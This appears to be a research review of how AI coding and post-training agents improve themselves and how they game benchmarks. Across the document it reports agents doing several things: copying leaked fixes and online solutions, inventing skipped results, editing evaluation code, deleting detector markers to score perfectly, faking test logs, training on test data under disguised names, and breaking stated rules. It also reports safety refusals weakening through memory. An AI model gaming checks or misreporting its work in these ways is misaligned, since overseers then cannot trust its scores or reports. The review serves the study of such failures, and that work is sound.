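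Poolside, a company that develops coding models, caught an exploit because one of its models scored suspiciously well. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a reinforcement learning run for the company's Laguna M.1 model. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of larger and more mature models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not rise as much, so the team suspected reward hacking.

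In SWE-Bench Pro, agents try to fix real problems in public software projects. Each task starts with the project as it was before its developers fixed the problem. But the packaged environments in which the agent worked still contained the project's later version history, including the fix, and the agent had learned to look it up. Poolside removed the later history and reported the flaw to the benchmark's creators.

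When the team read samples of the agent's work, they found a deeper exploit. The agent was searching for published solutions online. Blocking the code-hosting site GitHub helped on some benchmarks, but the agent tried web archives and software libraries instead. Removing internet access would break tasks that need it and would exclude a skill that real programmers use. Explicitly telling the agent not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

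Adams and colleagues found similar exploits in other companies' agents, so the problem isn't limited to one training run. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, by the makers of GSO, a benchmark for making code faster, reports that leading models exploit the evaluation on realistic tasks.

Poolside's first clue was that benchmarks disagreed, which depended on the other tests not sharing the flaw to the same extent. That was partly luck, because the team later found leftover history in several related benchmarks. A held-out test offers little protection if it leaks its answers in the same way as the test it is meant to check.

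### Reinforcement learning and hardened tests

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how readily 13 models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The tasks involve several steps of ordinary technical work, such as cleaning data, investigating logs and making code faster. Software records every command and file access, and a hidden evaluation checks the answers. The most common exploit, at 31% of the total, was inventing the results of a skipped step. Others included reading answers from files left near the task and changing the evaluation code.

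The rate at which models exploited the tests ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited the tests 0.6% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, do not overlap.

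This is good evidence that the two training methods produced different behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also lacked the examples that might have taught it to follow instructions properly. Other companies' models fit the same pattern, but they differ in many more ways. OpenAI's o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8%, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o, which was trained with less reinforcement learning. The Claude models' rates of zero suggest that reinforcement learning need not produce frequent exploits when combined with other training.

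Thaman also reports higher rates for R1-Zero in all four families of tasks, but that breakdown is less reliable than the overall difference. The paper describes at most 275 scored runs per model, so V3's overall rate corresponds to about two exploits, which is too few to produce the non-zero rates reported for V3 in all four families.

Thaman changed the environment by protecting the evaluation files, restricting access to other files, verifying each step and varying the intermediate results. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Most of the exploits were therefore unnecessary for completing the tasks. Protecting the evaluation files reduced exploits more than any other single change, but the changes worked much better together.

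Hardening addresses the exploits that a developer has thought of, and the incentive to find others grows as tasks get harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, which took about twice as many actions to solve honestly but left the same shortcuts open. None of the 13 models had a lower exploit rate on the harder versions than on the originals. The table shows results for five of the models.

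| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are each too small to be conclusive, but the overall pattern is clear. Similarly, *Kevin*'s developers found that their weaker model cheated when it could not write a working kernel. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low in a loop that keeps moving on to harder tasks.

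## Agents that rewrite their own code, tools and instructions

AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer improved programs that were separate from themselves. An agent can also rewrite its own harness, including the part that does the rewriting, so a good change might also improve later changes. Several agents have raised their task scores greatly this way, mostly from simple starting points. There is much less evidence that they also became better at improving themselves.

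### EURISKO and the rule that took the credit

The idea is older than language models. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that made discoveries by applying rules of thumb called heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to something valuable. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could revise another, or itself.

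EURISKO's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat had removed the program's bad ideas between runs, and claimed about 60% of the credit for the first win.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote for itself soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat could not see why until he watched it run. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was an early case of proxy gaming. The heuristics could edit the whole program, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually protected a small core of code from their edits.

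EURISKO also stopped making progress. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), beginning with AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that invented mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of Lisp code. AM started with a rule that two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting the condition about first items leaves a test of whether two lists have the same length, and from there AM reached the idea of number. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful one. As AM's concepts moved further from its starting point, their definitions grew longer and small changes mostly produced nonsense.

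Heuristics were even harder to change usefully, because each took up a lot of code. EURISKO split them into small labelled parts, so that changing one part usually made sense, but this set of parts suited only some kinds of discovery. Lenat and Brown concluded that such a program must keep finding new ways to represent its knowledge. Language models have largely removed this obstacle, since they can propose sensible edits to long programs in any common language, but they have not solved the problem of rules that are credited with discoveries they did not produce.

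### STOP: the same loop with two models

In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues revived the idea in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Its central program, the improver, takes some code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for other tasks, an unusually direct measure of its ability to improve code.

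With GPT-4 as the language model, the improver got better on average from round to round, and some versions used established search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it got worse. The initial improver returned its best new candidate without comparing it with the code it started from, so a batch of bad proposals could do lasting damage. Both models are now long out of date, but the comparison still shows that the same loop can make an improver better or worse depending on the model it uses.

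### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids that kind of damage by keeping old versions. It started with a coding agent with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system stores this agent and its working descendants in an archive and repeats four steps.

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working children are less likely.
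2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

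In the first step, an agent with score α and n working children has a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents.

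Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best score on a 50-task sample of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
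| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive did the most harm, because every later agent then inherited each bad edit. Removing self-modification, so that the original agent made every edit, did less harm. The system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 in the full run, though its progress soon tapered off. The full run cost about $22,000 and the version without self-modification about $10,000, so extra computation may explain some of the difference.

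The winning changes let the agent view part of a file, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Human engineers had already built such features into other agents, and the final score was similar to that of the best open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked. Much of the rise therefore came from catching up with existing agents after a deliberately basic start.

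The model that diagnosed failures could see the benchmark's hidden tests, so the agents might have stored answers. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the edits, and the improvements carried over to other benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well, beating the original agent by only about one point when run with either of two other language models.

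### A perfect score from deleted markers

Agents in the same system also sometimes faked the use of a tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one case in which an agent wrote a log showing that its tests had run and passed, although it had never run them. The log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent went on as if its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues tried using the loop to fix this. They had the harness add special markers to the log whenever it really ran a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding imitations and one for using tools properly, and its score was averaged over three tasks.

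One agent scored 1.67 with real improvements, such as removing imitated calls from its output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of edits. It had replaced the markers with a different log format, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing. The edit looks like routine tidying, and a code comment describes the new format as a "structured format". A loop that selected by score alone would have ranked this agent above the first.

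The researchers noticed because the archive records every edit. They had also hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that gaming was more common when they left it visible. Hiding the detector was not enough here, and Lenat's protected core was the more complete solution, because the agent could still change the code containing the markers the detector relied on.

### Scores of agents and of their descendants

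The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents partly by their test scores, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at rewriting itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by comparing each agent's score with that of its best descendant. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar system from 2025 that always builds on its best version so far, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the best descendants' scores.

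The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Its estimate is

successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 8 and 7 of 20. Agent B solves only 9, but its children solve 12 and 13. A's clade (A and its children) has a success rate of 45% and B's has 57%, so the system would usually build on B. The system draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random and picks the clade with the highest draw. Clades with few results have a wide range of plausible rates, so the system still picks them sometimes.

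This measure correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant. If every agent counts equally, regardless of how many tests its estimate is based on, the measure's advantage over the older methods on SWE-bench is smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.41 and 0.44.

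Wang and colleagues interpret the weak correlations as a mismatch between skill at tasks and skill at self-improvement, but noise could produce some of the same pattern. If an agent would solve 40% of all tasks, its score on a sample of ten will typically be off by about 15 points, whereas a clade's pooled results average out many such errors. Descendants also inherit code, so a clade may succeed just because its members share a good file editor. The clade measure is a better guide to where to search next, but it does not isolate skill at self-improvement.

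With 800 task attempts each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised a starting score of 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks to 56.7%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine raised it to 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The newer Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computation. It used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it keeps its processors busier.

A longer run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks raised the best agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the gain was smaller, from 34.8% to 40.1%. A leading human-designed agent with the same model scored 39.6% on those tasks, about the same as the search's best agent.

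The Self-Improving Coding Agent did less well in Wang and colleagues' comparison. It reached 50.0% on SWE-bench but could not continue past 360 of its 800 attempts because it kept producing prompts too long for its language model to read. In the original experiments by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues, the agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench, but it improved little on mathematics and science questions. The underlying model could already answer most of those without help, so the harness could add little.

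### Skills written by people and by models

An agent can also change its written instructions without changing its code. Many agents now load "skills", folders that explain how to do a kind of task and may include scripts or reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness.

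Skills that the agents wrote for themselves did not help. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports that on an earlier version of the benchmark, human-written skills added 16.2 points and model-written ones made almost no difference (−1.3). Li and colleagues tested three strong agents on the current version, and success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with model-written skills than with none. Some of the skills were confidently wrong, but the loss overstates how bad the advice was, because in other cases the agent either left its skill unopened or spent effort writing it that could have gone to the task.

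These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, with no feedback. Feedback makes a large difference. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, had an agent test each skill, read the record of what went wrong, and revise the skill, while a separate reviewer checked each revision. On 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, a GPT-6 Luna agent succeeded 45.5% of the time without skills, 42.9% with skills it wrote in advance, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with skills revised through testing. The comparison with human-written skills is a little unfair, because the agent tuned a skill for each task while people had to write theirs independently of the benchmark. But the finding that models cannot write useful skills now applies only to skills written without testing.

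### Optimisation instability

Feedback can also make instructions swing back and forth. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), researchers at the Harvard-affiliated Clinical Augmented Intelligence group had AI agents repeatedly rewrite the instructions for finding symptoms in medical records. They reported that sensitivity, the share of true cases found, jumped between 100% and zero from one round to the next. The swings were worst for the rarest symptom, brain fog from long COVID, which affected 3% of patients.

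For brain fog, one version was 95% accurate without finding a single case. Answering "no" for every patient would have been 97% accurate, so this version must have raised some false alarms. The small number of cases probably made the swings larger. In a validation set of 100 patients, only three would have brain fog, and changing the answer for one of them would move sensitivity by 33 points.

CLAI tried two remedies. In the first, another agent monitored the process and intervened, but it overcorrected and made the swings worse. In the second, an agent chose the best version from all the rounds after they had finished. This prevented the collapse, and the chosen instructions beat expert-written word lists by 331% on brain fog and 7% on chest pain. Keeping old versions helped, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, though choosing among them using noisy scores creates other problems.

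### Safety behaviour that weakens

An agent's task score can improve while its unmeasured behaviour gets worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shuai Shao and colleagues, calls this "misevolution" and looks for it in agents that update their weights, memory, tools or ways of working. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B went from refusing 99.4% of requests for harmful code to refusing 54.4% after it collected memories of its earlier work.

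The memories were records of ordinary tasks, and no attacker had tampered with them. The long series of examples in which the agent did as asked probably made it more likely to do so again. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material restored only some of the refusals. Shao and colleagues also describe a customer service agent that learns from past ratings that refunds please customers, and starts giving refunds to people who have not asked.

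The coding scores above would not show this regression. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have also found safety declining without an attacker, and that a corrupted skill in a shared library can spread from one agent to others. They also describe a financial trading system that, as a precaution, lets its agent rewrite only a structured set of rules that people can inspect and roll back.

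### Evaluators that change with the agent

In most of these loops the evaluator stays the same, so a loop can run out of improvements that the evaluator can measure. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve too. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

In each stage of the search, one fixed evaluator scores every agent while the system develops possible replacements for that evaluator. At the end of the stage, the system tests the candidates on held-out examples with known answers, such as code changes that human reviewers accepted or rejected. A candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on these examples. If one does, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, since mixing scores from the two would make the rankings meaningless.

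This limits how far the standard can slip. If each measured accuracy is within η of the true one, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

where Q is an evaluator's true accuracy on examples of that kind. With measurements good to 3 points, a replacement could be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaced. The guarantee covers only the kinds of example in the test. It doesn't cover new kinds of output that agents may produce to please the evaluator.

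In a search for better agents on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, while one from a search with fixed evaluators passed 75.0%. The search with fixed evaluators had stopped finding better agents, while the other was still improving. However, all the evolved agents' scores are multiples of 1/28, so the held-out set may have only 28 tasks and the gap may be only two.

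The results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers and evolving reviewers judged them. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers, compared with 21.8% of those from a run that used a fixed reviewer and cost about the same. But one of the four reviewers came from the same search, and the strictest accepted only 2% of the papers. The papers may be better, or the agents may have learned to write what AI reviewers accept.

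AI reviewers that were evolved without a correction accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The final reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. However, the correction treats every AI-written paper that the previous reviewer accepted as bad, without checking whether any deserved acceptance.

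In mathematics, an agent developed with an evolving grader averaged 4.33 out of 7 for its proofs, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system, a difference well within the margin of error. A smaller share of its proofs earned full marks, 48.3% compared with 55.0%. An evolving evaluator can keep a search going, but without an outside measure of the work, it is hard to tell whether the search is making progress.

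### Better at tasks or better at improving

A direct test of whether an agent has become better at making improvements would give an early and a late version of it the same systems to improve, on the same budget, and compare the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run comes close. The best agent scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench when the system's own descendants made the edits than when the original agent made them all. More of the new agents could also still edit code, about 51% compared with about 33%. This is reasonable evidence of better self-editing, though the difference in cost between the two runs weakens it.

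Tao and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment. The agent that writes skills follows a meta-skill, which is a skill for improving other skills. Before the main test, the agent used the same procedure to revise the meta-skill itself. The most important revision set a stricter standard of evidence, counting a fix only if a test run showed progress on the failure it was meant to address. The success rate was 55.9% with skills written using the original meta-skill and 60.7% with skills written using the revised one. As in Lenat's program, the scoring code was out of the agent's reach.

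Fourteen tasks in mathematics and media production account for about 80% of the gain, while results in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial systems got slightly worse. The comparison shows only that the revised meta-skill is better at improving task skills. For the process to accelerate, it would also have to be better at improving itself, and keep getting better in later rounds.

People also designed the search around these agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its archive or its rule for choosing parents, and none of the harness systems here changes its underlying language model. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their final agent, its SWE-bench score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% with no further edits. The original agent scored 19.0% with the same new model, so the improved harness was necessary to benefit from it. But the self-improvement loop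 did not produce the new model, and an agent would have to train a model to achieve such a gain through its own work.

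## Agents that run the training of other models

Several benchmarks test whether an agent can train a language model by itself. They mostly cover post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The agent chooses the data and the method, runs the training, scores the result and tries again. Agents can now complete this process, and one system came close to the best human entry in a public competition. But most agents keep refining their first plan, and some have raised their scores by training on the test data.

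### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, to make a small base model as good as possible at one benchmark. It used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks. The agents had internet access but no starter code or training data. They were not allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. An AI judge read the code from each run, and any run it flagged received the base model's score.

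The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official post-trained versions of the same models. The average gives each benchmark a weight proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

so benchmarks on which official post-training gained less count for more. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
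|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
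| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, even when they have the knowledge. Including a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised their average score from 7.5% to 18.1%. The agent's models beat that figure only because of function calling, in which a model turns a request into a correctly written command. On the other six benchmarks combined, they did slightly worse than the base models with examples. The training still achieved something, since the trained models mostly had to answer without examples, but much of it taught them to present what they already knew. For the same reason, Rank and colleagues expect gains up to about 30% to be fairly easy. Approaching 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods.

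Models trained by agents sometimes beat the developers' own versions on a single skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, Google was building a general-purpose model, and PostTrainBench does not measure whether a model gets worse at other tasks when an agent trains it for one.

Claude Opus 4.5's average score flattened after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. Other agents stopped after two or three hours. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often stopped before ten hours. Better models helped more than longer runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%.

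Agents can run the evaluation script as often as they like, so the final score does not come from a strictly held-out test. In one run, an agent twice scored its model on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems before submitting it. Choosing among a few checkpoints this way inflates the score only slightly, but running the script also shows the agent what the test contains.

### Training on the test

When Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more agents, the judge flagged five agents a total of 23 times for contamination, meaning that it found test data in the training data. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of these flags in 84 runs, and eight of the 12 were on HumanEval.

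Some agents used the test set as training data. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Other agents typed test questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of functions from the test but kept their logic and test cases, which made the copying harder to spot. Other cases were less blatant, since an agent could break the rules by accident. One public training set contains problems derived from HumanEval, and the function-calling benchmark stores its test questions in a file labelled "train".

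Agents that knew the rules sometimes still broke them. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid interface. Around the seventh hour, after several training attempts had produced garbled output, it generated data that way. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text that the model could still read. Forgetting does not explain every violation. Kimi K2.5 submitted an official post-trained model as its own work, after writing in its script that all its attempts at fine-tuning had produced garbage. Both agents broke the rules after honest attempts had failed, which fits Thaman's finding that harder tasks lead to more exploits.

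Rank and colleagues' inference that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat is based on Claude Opus 4.6's record, and the rest of their results do not support it as a general rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and received no flags, while MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 ranked near the bottom and received several. Which company made the model seems to matter more than how capable it is.

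Runs that the judge flagged for cheating received the base model's score, so the 23.2% excludes the cheating it caught but includes any it missed. Later researchers have added stronger safeguards. The system in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) can train only from the assigned base model and cannot change the evaluation scripts. It also records a digital fingerprint of every data source so auditors can check what went into training. Companies face similar risks in their internal research. OpenAI reported that some of its agents altered evaluation settings in July 2026.

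Agents can also make real progress and cheat in the same piece of work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes attempts to break the speed record for training a small image classifier, which stood at 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat it. Claude Fable cut the time to 1.828 seconds by processing the images at lower resolution, a real gain of 7.6%. An audit attributed other, larger speedups that Fable reported to gaming, some of it deliberate.

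### Agents that keep their first plan

Agents also waste much of their time on a poor choice of method. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They separate an agent's strategy, which consists of the training algorithm, the source of the data and the order of training stages, from details such as the learning rate and the format of the data. If an agent never changes its initial strategy s₁, the points it leaves on the table are

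V* − V(run) = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V(run)]

where V* is the best score possible with any strategy, V*(s₁) is the best possible with the initial one, and V(run) is the best score in the run. Suppose the best strategy could reach 80%, the agent's strategy could reach 70%, and the run reached 65%. Better tuning can then recover at most 5 of the missing 15 points.

The agents nearly always kept their initial strategy. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, only 74, or 2.1%, differed in strategy. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because Lim and colleagues could identify the data source for both runs in only 1,401 pairs. If the other pairs changed data source as often as these did, the total would still be under 4%.

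The initial choice also depended more on the agent than on the task. Where Lim and colleagues could identify this choice, Anthropic's Claude Code started 72% of the time by training all of the model's weights to imitate example answers, while OpenAI's Codex CLI started 90% of the time by training a small add-on to the weights. This difference appeared with every base model and benchmark.

Lim and colleagues then tested whether better information would help. They had Claude Opus 4.6 train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave Claude a journal of its experiments, a library of practical advice, and a second agent that diagnosed the model's checkpoints. Claude closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and the official version on three benchmarks with these aids and 48.6% without them. Removing the second agent lowered performance the most.

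But the improvement came from better execution. In one run from each benchmark, the training agent followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On HumanEval, the second agent advised abandoning imitation training, which had reached a plateau according to the journal. The training agent wrote a reinforcement learning script but never ran it, and instead trained 14 variants of the old method. Many of the 21 strategy suggestions repeated the same advice, so the agent did not make 21 independent decisions, but it did have many chances to reconsider.

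People could change the agent's strategy. When a person insisted on reinforcement learning before training began, the agent carried it out competently and then stuck to that strategy too. Lim and colleagues also restarted a finished run on each benchmark from a point partway through and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative. The new runs beat the originals on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its existing strategy every time.

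These comparisons show that a better approach was available, but not that agents should generally switch more often. Each benchmark had only one comparison, and the researchers chose when to switch and what to switch to after seeing the finished run. In one of the few PostTrainBench runs where an agent did switch, it changed to preference optimisation, and the score on its internal measure rose from 0.713 to 0.727 while the score on an external measure fell from 0.539 to 0.478.

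Newer models may behave differently. Lim and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 partly because the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very inconsistent results or trained on test data in preliminary runs, so contamination did not disappear as models improved.

### A-Evolve-Training and its misleading internal score

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that changed its approach partway through a training campaign. The system post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public Nvidia competition in which models solve logic puzzles, such as ones involving equations or bit manipulation. The campaign took several weeks and had four rounds, each with the same steps.

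1. Eight identical agents start from copies of the same human-tested workspace. One runs the original training recipe to measure how much scores vary by chance, and each of the others explores a different kind of change.
2. The agents edit the data and code, run the training, fix failures and record the score of each checkpoint.
3. A collector agent combines their results with scores from the competition's public leaderboard in a report with five fixed sections.
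4. A "meta agent" uses the report to rewrite the search policy, which tells the next eight agents what to explore, which settings to inherit and which dead ends to avoid.

The working agents have no memory of earlier rounds, and a successful recipe never replaces the original workspace. In an earlier design, agents specialised in data, training and evaluation built on each other's unfinished work, as a human team would. That design failed because unnoticed changes accumulated along with the intended ones, so nobody could tell which change had affected the score.

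The table shows the internal score, which the agents could measure themselves, and the best leaderboard score after each round.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | Human-written recipe |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Improve basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combine successful changes and check for noise |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Work on the weakest type of puzzle |
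| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalance the data and choose checkpoints differently |

The final model ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, and the best human entry scored 0.87. The loop gained 0.06 over its starting recipe, which had been 0.07 below the top score.

For two rounds, the internal score was a good proxy for the leaderboard score. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest, and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose to between 0.93 and 0.94 in the best cases, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. In a separate test, an agent gave equations less weight in training, which lowered the internal score on equations but did not make the leaderboard score worse.

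A difference in the mix of puzzles could produce this pattern. If equations made up half of the internal test but only a twentieth of the leaderboard test, a gain of 0.17 on equations would add 0.085 to the internal score and less than 0.01 to the leaderboard score. The agents may also have tuned the training to the particular kinds of equation in the internal test. In either case, P had stopped measuring T well, although no agent had broken a rule.

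The meta agent then changed the search policy from seeking the highest internal score to seeking changes that might lower that score while raising the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system revised what counted as evidence instead of only optimising within fixed rules.

The system had more help with this than "discovery" suggests. Before the campaign, people wrote the data pipeline, training code and evaluation code and checked that they ran. They also wrote a "constitution" that the meta agent could read but not change. Under its rules, the leaderboard was the final authority, and the meta agent had to use the gap between the two scores to judge how far to trust the internal one. It also had to try a different category of change if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. The meta agent therefore did not have to work out which score to trust,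 but it did identify which part of the internal score had become misleading and find other changes to try. The rule about stalled scores resembles the explicit choice between continuing and switching that Lim and colleagues recommend, which may help explain why this system moved on from its first plan when theirs did not.

The leaderboard was therefore both an evaluator inside the loop and a measure of its success. The loop was closed, but it depended on an external signal that people had built. Without that signal, the third round would have looked like the best of the four. Because the search used the leaderboard after every round, the final 0.86 is not a held-out result. A test on new puzzles would be stronger evidence.

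An internal gain of 0.09 that brought a leaderboard gain of only 0.01 is clear evidence that the proxy had become misleading. The evidence that the new policy worked better is much weaker. It consists of another gain of 0.01 in a single campaign that nobody has repeated, and in that campaign the system had found that small internal gains could be noise. Shi and colleagues have since run the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but they had no human results to compare with, so those runs show only that the process works at that scale.

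### Results from October to December 2026

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) includes a harder post-training task than those in PostTrainBench. An agent has 30 hours on sixteen chips to improve a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at financial research. The model has already been post-trained, so fixing its answer format improves its score only slightly. The agent gets 27 sample questions, and the final test uses 126 unseen ones.

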